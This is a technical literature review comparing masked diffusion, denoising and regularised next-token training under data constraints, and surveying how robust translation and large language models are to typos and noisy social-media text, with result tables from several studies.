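Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, trained next-token and diffusion models repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens. The next-token models reached their best validation loss, 3.71, after 50 epochs, then began to overfit. The diffusion models were far worse after one epoch but reached 3.55 after 500. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, found a similar crossover with models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. A diffusion model trained on 500 million unique tokens performed about as well as a next-token model trained on three times as many. *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language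 Models* (2026) also reports that next-token training learns faster but overfits earlier.

Both 2025 papers attribute masked diffusion's advantage to its objective, which teaches a model to predict tokens in any order, not just from left to right. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that masking some of the input of a next-token model did not improve validation loss, but training it on 16 different token orders brought the loss close to that of diffusion. Ni and colleagues found that adding noise to the input did help next-token models, but not enough to match diffusion. They also point out that diffusion uses more computation and that every new mask turns a text into a new training example.

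In *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion. They trained models with 600 million parameters on 3 billion tokens for 120 epochs. One of these models combined the masked input used in diffusion with the ordinary next-token loss.

| Training | Average accuracy on six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | 46.83 |
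| Next-token prediction on masked input | 47.98 |
| Masked diffusion | 48.08 |
| Next-token prediction, stronger weight decay | 49.95 |
| Next-token prediction, dropout in the feed-forward layers | 51.30 |

Masking the input accounts for 92% of diffusion's gain. Two standard ways to limit overfitting, weight decay (which penalises large weights) and dropout (which switches off random parts of the network), do better than either masking or diffusion. Masking fully prevented overfitting at a ratio of 0.3 but not at 0.1. It is unclear why masking helped here and not in the experiments of Prabhudesai and colleagues, who used smaller models, less text and a different way of hiding tokens.

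Newer evidence suggests that poorly regularised baselines caused most of the original gap. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) first reproduced the gap with the usual weight decay. Their model with 257 million parameters had a loss of 3.88 for next-token prediction and 3.60 for diffusion. With much stronger weight decay, the losses fell to 3.42 and 3.48. The diffusion figure is an upper bound on the true loss, so the two are about equal.

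Random masking still added something. Xu and colleagues kept the strong weight decay and trained on a clean and a masked copy of each text:

$$L=L_{\text{next}}(x)+\lambda L_{\text{next}}(\tilde{x})$$

The second term lowered the loss at every model size and in all five matched runs. The loss fell by about 0.006 in the smallest model (72 million parameters) and by 0.03, from 3.347 to 3.317, in the largest (1.4 billion). Xu and colleagues estimate that, with 200 to 400 million training tokens, adding the term helped as much as having 1.3 times as much distinct text. The largest model also improved on six of eight downstream measures. The method needs two passes per example, but extra training on clean text would probably not have produced the same gain, because the researchers tuned the number of epochs for the baseline.

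According to *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025), when a model repeats its data no more than 16 times, about 1/64 of the training can go to masked diffusion without reducing next-token performance. The model also becomes better at using context on both sides than one trained on diffusion alone. *Tuning the Implicit Regularizer of Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) separates informative masks, which leave enough information to predict the hidden tokens, from masks that hide too much or nothing relevant. Concentrating training on the informative masking rates improved a model with 50 million parameters.

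Translation models also train many times on the same sentence pairs, so the same concern about baselines applies to them. A denoising loss may seem to teach a model about language when it only limits overfitting, which stronger weight decay or dropout in the control might also do.

The comparison between masking and the objective applies less well to translation. A language model's input and output are the same text, so predicting the usual targets from masked input already includes predicting the hidden words. In translation, the targets are in another language, so masking the source as augmentation does not train the model to restore it. These studies also measured performance only on clean text, so they provide no evidence about typing errors or other noise.

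## Measurements of released translation and language models

Most experiments on denoising losses used small translation models, but many people now translate with large multilingual models or general-purpose language models. Some of these tolerate typos well even though their developers added no loss for that purpose, which weakens the practical case for denoising losses in translation. However, small models remain sensitive to typos, and typos still lower the accuracy of much larger language models on reasoning questions.

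### Typing errors and the COMET-slope

*Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?* (Peters and Martins, 2024) compares four kinds of system. OPUS models are encoder-decoder Transformers for a single language pair, with 74 to 235 million parameters. NLLB is an encoder-decoder model from Meta's No Language Left Behind project, tested in its 3.3-billion-parameter version. Tower is a decoder-only language model with 7 billion parameters, tuned for translation. GPT-3.5 is an older OpenAI chat model of undisclosed size.

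Peters and Martins added four kinds of typing error to Wikipedia-style test sentences. They swapped two neighbouring letters, deleted a letter, doubled a letter or replaced a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard. For each kind, they damaged between 10% and 100% of the words and measured how far the COMET score fell. They gave COMET the clean source sentence, so the noise affected only the translation model.

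The COMET-slope summarises the decline in one number. If $p_k$ is the share of damaged words in test $k$ and $\Delta_k$ is the change in COMET from the clean score, they fit a straight line through zero, $\Delta_k\approx s\,p_k$. By least squares, the slope is

$$s=\frac{\sum_k p_k\,\Delta_k}{\sum_k p_k^2}$$

A slope of −20 predicts a loss of 20 points if every word contains an error and 2 points if a tenth of them do. These are the English-French results:

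| Model | Clean COMET | Swapped letters | Deleted letters | Doubled letters | Keyboard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 87.7 | −71.0 | −64.3 | −47.4 | −73.4 |
| NLLB | 88.1 | −21.8 | −21.6 | −3.6 | −25.1 |
| Tower | 88.8 | −18.7 | −18.6 | −2.9 | −27.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.8 | −4.5 | −7.3 | −1.3 | −8.2 |

On clean text, OPUS is only 0.4 points behind NLLB and 1.1 behind GPT-3.5. The slopes predict that swapping letters in 10% of the words would lower the score by 7.1 points for OPUS, 2.2 for NLLB and 0.4 for GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5's slope for swapped letters is between −3.8 and −6.8 in seven of the eight translation directions, but −20.9 from Korean into English.

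The slope mostly reflects results under heavy noise, because the fit weights each noise level in proportion to $p_k^2$. The test with every word damaged has 100 times the weight of the test with 10% damaged. Ordinary text is much cleaner. About 2.2% of the English words in MTNT, the Reddit corpus, are misspelled. If the straight line holds at that level, swapped letters would lower OPUS's score by about 1.5 points, NLLB's by 0.5 and GPT-3.5's by 0.1.

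### Social media text

The larger models also do better on MTNT. In English-French, OPUS scored 77.5, NLLB 79.2, Tower 80.7 and GPT-3.5 81.3. The 3.8-point gap between OPUS and GPT-3.5 is more than three times the gap on clean text. Slang and unfamiliar topics could explain much of it, though. Further training on MTNT's translated posts raised OPUS to 79.4, slightly above NLLB's score without such training.

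A second test came closer to isolating the noise. MultiLexNorm is a collection of social media posts, mostly tweets, that people have also rewritten in standard spelling. It has no reference translations, so Peters and Martins used a model that estimates translation quality from the source and the translation alone. If $x$ is the corrected post, $\tilde{x}$ the original one and $t(\cdot)$ the system's translation, the measure is

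$$\Delta\text{QE}=\text{QE}\big(x,\,t(x)\big)-\text{QE}\big(x,\,t(\tilde{x})\big)$$

A value near zero means that the nonstandard spelling did little harm. In English-German, the drop was 6.5 points for OPUS, 2.7 for NLLB, 1.7 for Tower and 1.2 for GPT-3.5. In Spanish-English, OPUS lost 2.8 points and NLLB 2.4, so the larger encoder-decoder model had almost no advantage. These results are better evidence about real noise than the MTNT scores, because each system translated both versions of the same post, but they depend on an automatic estimate of quality.

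### Correcting the source before translation

A developer can correct the input before translation instead of making the translation model robust. Peters and Martins tried JamSpell, a fast spell checker that uses a few words of context, and a 1.2-billion-parameter mT5 model that they had trained to correct misspellings. When at least half of the English words contained errors, mT5 raised OPUS's English-French score by more than 40 COMET points. NLLB and Tower gained less, and correction slightly lowered GPT-3.5's score. Correcting clean text lowered scores by at most about 0.1 points with mT5 and by less than half a point with JamSpell.

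On MTNT, both correctors lowered the average score of every system by at least a point. Correcting the input with mT5 improved 29% of Tower's translations and made 35% worse. Because MTNT has few misspellings to fix, a corrector can easily do more harm by changing names and slang than good by fixing errors. Always choosing the best of the uncorrected and corrected versions would raise OPUS's score by 1.1 points and GPT-3.5's by 0.8, so knowing when to correct would help even a strong model.

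### NLLB and M2M

Size and multilingual training evidently do not by themselves account for the larger models' tolerance. Peters and Martins also tested M2M-1.2B, an earlier multilingual encoder-decoder model from Meta, and the 1.3-billion-parameter version of NLLB. When they swapped letters in English-French translation inputs, the smaller NLLB model declined about as slowly as the 3.3-billion-parameter version, while M2M lost nearly as much as OPUS.

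A denoising loss isn't the obvious explanation either. Meta tried one for NLLB but left it out of the final training because its benefit became negligible once the data included back-translations. Peters and Martins say that none of the open models they tested used a technique designed for robustness. Denoising may still have affected NLLB indirectly, through the jointly trained model that produced many of the back-translations.

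Several other differences could matter:

- **Data.** NLLB's training set contains over 18 billion sentence pairs, many of them collected automatically from the web. Real web text includes misspellings, and a misspelled sentence paired with a normal translation works like augmentation without a restoring loss. Back-translated source sentences may contain machine errors as well.
- **Tokeniser.** Meta built a new vocabulary of 256,000 tokens for NLLB. Keyboard errors raise the average number of tokens per English word from 1.40 to 2.20 with NLLB's tokeniser and from 1.25 to 2.71 with OPUS's. There is no matching figure for M2M.
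- **Distillation.** Meta trained some of the smaller NLLB models to imitate the largest one. Peters and Martins describe only their 600-million-parameter version this way, and it tolerated noise less well than the 1.3-billion-parameter version. Its smaller size could be the reason.

The comparison suggests the hypothesis that varied and imperfect training data can teach a model to handle typos, but it can't test this because the two models differ in too many ways. A test would train one architecture several times, changing only the data or only the tokeniser, with and without a denoising loss. The comparison does show that an encoder-decoder model can become fairly robust to typing errors without a denoising loss in its own training.

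*An Empirical Study on the Robustness of Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (Supryadi, Pan and Xiong, 2024) provides a better comparison for distillation because it includes two NLLB models of the same size. Supryadi, Pan and Xiong used four versions of NLLB to translate 1,001 noisy Indonesian tweets into Chinese. They also scored the translations by counting and weighting errors by hand.

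| Model | BLEU | Human quality score |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million, distilled | 11.4 | 2.2 |
| 1.3 billion, distilled | 11.0 | 5.5 |
| 1.3 billion, not distilled | 12.6 | 10.7 |
| 3.3 billion, not distilled | 14.0 | 12.2 |

The undistilled 1.3-billion-parameter model did much better than the distilled one in the human evaluation. In Meta's tests on clean Wikipedia-style text, averaged over many languages, the distilled model was slightly ahead. Distillation may therefore reduce tolerance of noisy text, which would matter because people can run small distilled models cheaply. But the tweets have no corrected versions for comparison, so the difference could also come from their subject matter or from this language pair.

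### Real misspellings and pre-training by denoising

mT5, like T5, learned to restore hidden spans of text in pre-training. Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025), in *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*, compared five sizes of it with four other models. They collected misspellings from Wikipedia's edit history and inserted them into tests of inference (whether one sentence follows from another) and of classifying user requests. For a third task, finding names, they generated keyboard errors instead. All models were fine-tuned on clean data, and typically 8% to 15% of the words in the noisy tests were wrong.

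On average over tasks and languages, all seven models with denoising pre-training lost less than the two trained by next-token prediction, Falcon-7B and BLOOM-7B. The five mT5 models lost between 2.3 and 3.0 percentage points, and the masked language models XLM-R and mBERT lost 3.3 and 3.6. Falcon-7B lost 3.7 and BLOOM-7B lost 4.3.

The pattern doesn't hold in every task. On inference, Falcon and BLOOM lost 5.7 and 5.4 points, less than XLM-R (6.1) and mBERT (6.5). Their disadvantage was in finding names, where a decoder-only model can't use the words that follow a name. Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues suspect that mT5's advantage comes mainly from its much larger training corpus. The averages also cover different languages, because Falcon and BLOOM don't support all six.

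Larger models did not consistently lose less accuracy. The largest mT5 model, with 13 billion parameters, lost the least, but the smallest, with 300 million, lost the second least. On the inference task, the smallest model scored only 69% on clean text, compared with 87% for the largest, so it had less accuracy to lose.

### Typos in questions to language models

Typos harm general language models most in multi-step reasoning. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put one wrong or misplaced letter into 10% of the words in four benchmarks, including GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

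| Model | Clean | Keyboard errors | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8 | 81.5 | 85.8 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 90.5 | 75.8 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 79.8 | 81.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9 | 73.2 | 70.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6 | 55.0 | 53.9 |

Keyboard errors lowered GPT-5.4's score by 9 points without extended reasoning and by 15 with it. Some of these losses don't show fragility, because the typos could also alter numbers. If a swap turns 14 apples into 41, it changes the question, and no model can recover the original from the text. When swapped letters or digits affected a number in GSM8K, 77% of previously correct answers became wrong, compared with 33% when no number was affected.

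Typos lowered maths scores less in a study that left numbers intact. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, tested 18 open models in up to 12 languages with typos that imitate how people use their keyboards. The Qwen models' average on maths problems fell from about 40% to 27% when 70% of the words had typos. In Zhu and colleagues' test, the four open models' average fell from 69% on clean problems to 19% when 30% of the words had keyboard errors. The models and languages differ, but leaving the numbers intact probably explains part of the difference.

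In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 on multiple-choice questions with typos, extra spaces, missing function words, and split or merged words. They averaged each model's largest drop on each benchmark, which came to 6.5 points for Claude and 9.3 for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. By the same measure, open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters lost 7.1 to 9.4 points. Typos alone lowered Claude's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by only about 2 points. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so these figures may overstate the fragility of the best current ones.

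Larger models are often more robust within a family, but size does not reliably predict robustness across families. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, typos lowered the score of the smallest Gemma 3 model by 9.9% and that of the largest by 3.7%. *LANTERN* (2026) finds no clear correlation between size and tolerance of typos. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) reports that Qwen2-7B lost nearly nine times as much accuracy to typos as Qwen2.5-7B, a newer model of the same size. In the same study, swapping neighbouring words lowered the accuracy of the 28 most competent models by an average of only 2.2 percentage points. Position prediction trains a model for word-order errors like these, which do relatively little harm to the models tested.

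Correcting prompts has proved unreliable. Zhu and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B repair the text before answering. The repair recovered half of the loss from keyboard errors on GSM8K, but on questions about short passages accuracy fell from 73% to 13% because the repair changed details in the passages. Spell checking improved results for keyboard errors but worsened them for swapped letters. Each test used only 100 questions, so small differences could be due to chance.

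### Training language models on damaged instructions

Restoring damaged text works better when the text is a short instruction. In *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) chose the changes to letters or words that would do the most harm. They then compared several remedies on three classification tasks, using Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and Flan-T5, an encoder-decoder model. The table shows how much accuracy each model lost, as a percentage of its accuracy with undamaged instructions.

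| Remedy | Llama 3 | Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.2 | 5.9 |
| Majority vote over several rewritten instructions | 14.2 | 2.6 |
| Matching the hidden vectors of clean instructions | 12.5 | 4.1 |
| Repeated rewriting by the untrained model | 11.9 | 2.1 |
| Repeated rewriting after training on 2,900 pairs | 8.2 | 2.1 |

Training the model to restore instructions reduced the average loss by 59%, the best result overall. It helped mainly with replaced words, while rewriting without this training worked better for letter errors. Some of the training pairs came from PromptBench, which also supplied the test instructions, so the model may have seen similar errors in training. The model writes out a repaired instruction before it answers, so the method is closer to source correction than to an auxiliary loss. Matching hidden vectors does not require this step, but it was less effective on average.

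Training on damaged instructions without restoring them has smaller and less consistent effects. In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) tuned Qwen and Llama models on instructions with deleted, shuffled, replaced, inserted or misspelled words. They tested Qwen-2.5-7B on difficult reasoning tasks in which every instruction was damaged. The model scored 54.9 before tuning, 50.6 after tuning on clean instructions and 54.8 when half the tuning instructions were damaged. Adding noise thus avoided nearly all of the loss caused by clean tuning but didn't improve on the original model. On MMLU, the corresponding differences were a few tenths of a point.

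Fine-tuning with moderate noise may work best. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a small model kept at least 50% accuracy with up to 40% of its input corrupted. After fine-tuning on sequences with half the tokens corrupted, it could tolerate 90% corruption, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean input. Fine-tuning with 90% corruption lowered accuracy on clean input from 99.9% to 60%. The same approach generally helped Llama-3-8B too, most clearly on factual questions.

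*Noisy Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Code LLMs* (2026) describes a method in which a programming model repairs each noisy prompt and also learns from its answers to the repaired version. Removing the repair step lowered the average score of a 1.3-billion-parameter model by 2.5 percentage points with letter errors and 3.1 with word errors. This suggests that restoration can help beyond training on noise alone, but the result comes from one small model, and the method uses reinforcement learning with no restoring loss on an encoder. *Towards Self-Robust LLMs* (2026) instead trains a model to give similar outputs for clean and noisy versions of a prompt, much as consistency penalties do in translation.

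### Where an auxiliary loss could still be worthwhile

Ordinary rates of misspelling barely reduce a large model's translation quality between widely used languages, so a restoring loss could improve its handling of typos only slightly. Adding the loss would require further training, which is expensive, and outsiders can't do that with a closed model such as GPT-3.5.

Small models have more to gain, and developers still need them for cheap or offline translation. For ordinary misspellings, though, developers have simpler options. JamSpell corrects more than 10,000 tokens per second on a laptop, and in earlier experiments, training on misspellings without a restoring loss gave nearly all the benefit. The case for a restoring loss is stronger when words are missing, as in the Chinese dialogue tests, because a spell checker can't supply a dropped pronoun.

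Denoising losses may also be useful for specialised models and languages with little data. *Beyond Clean Text* (2026) tested models that detect events in Bangla news. The best small encoder scored 68.9 on clean text but lost an average of 14.6 points on misspelled or badly transcribed text, while large language models were more stable. Adding noisy speech transcripts to the training data narrowed the gap considerably. A denoising loss might narrow it further, but the study doesn't include one.

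MultiLexNorm pairs real social media posts with corrected versions in 13 languages, so it would suit the missing comparison between small models trained with and without token recovery.
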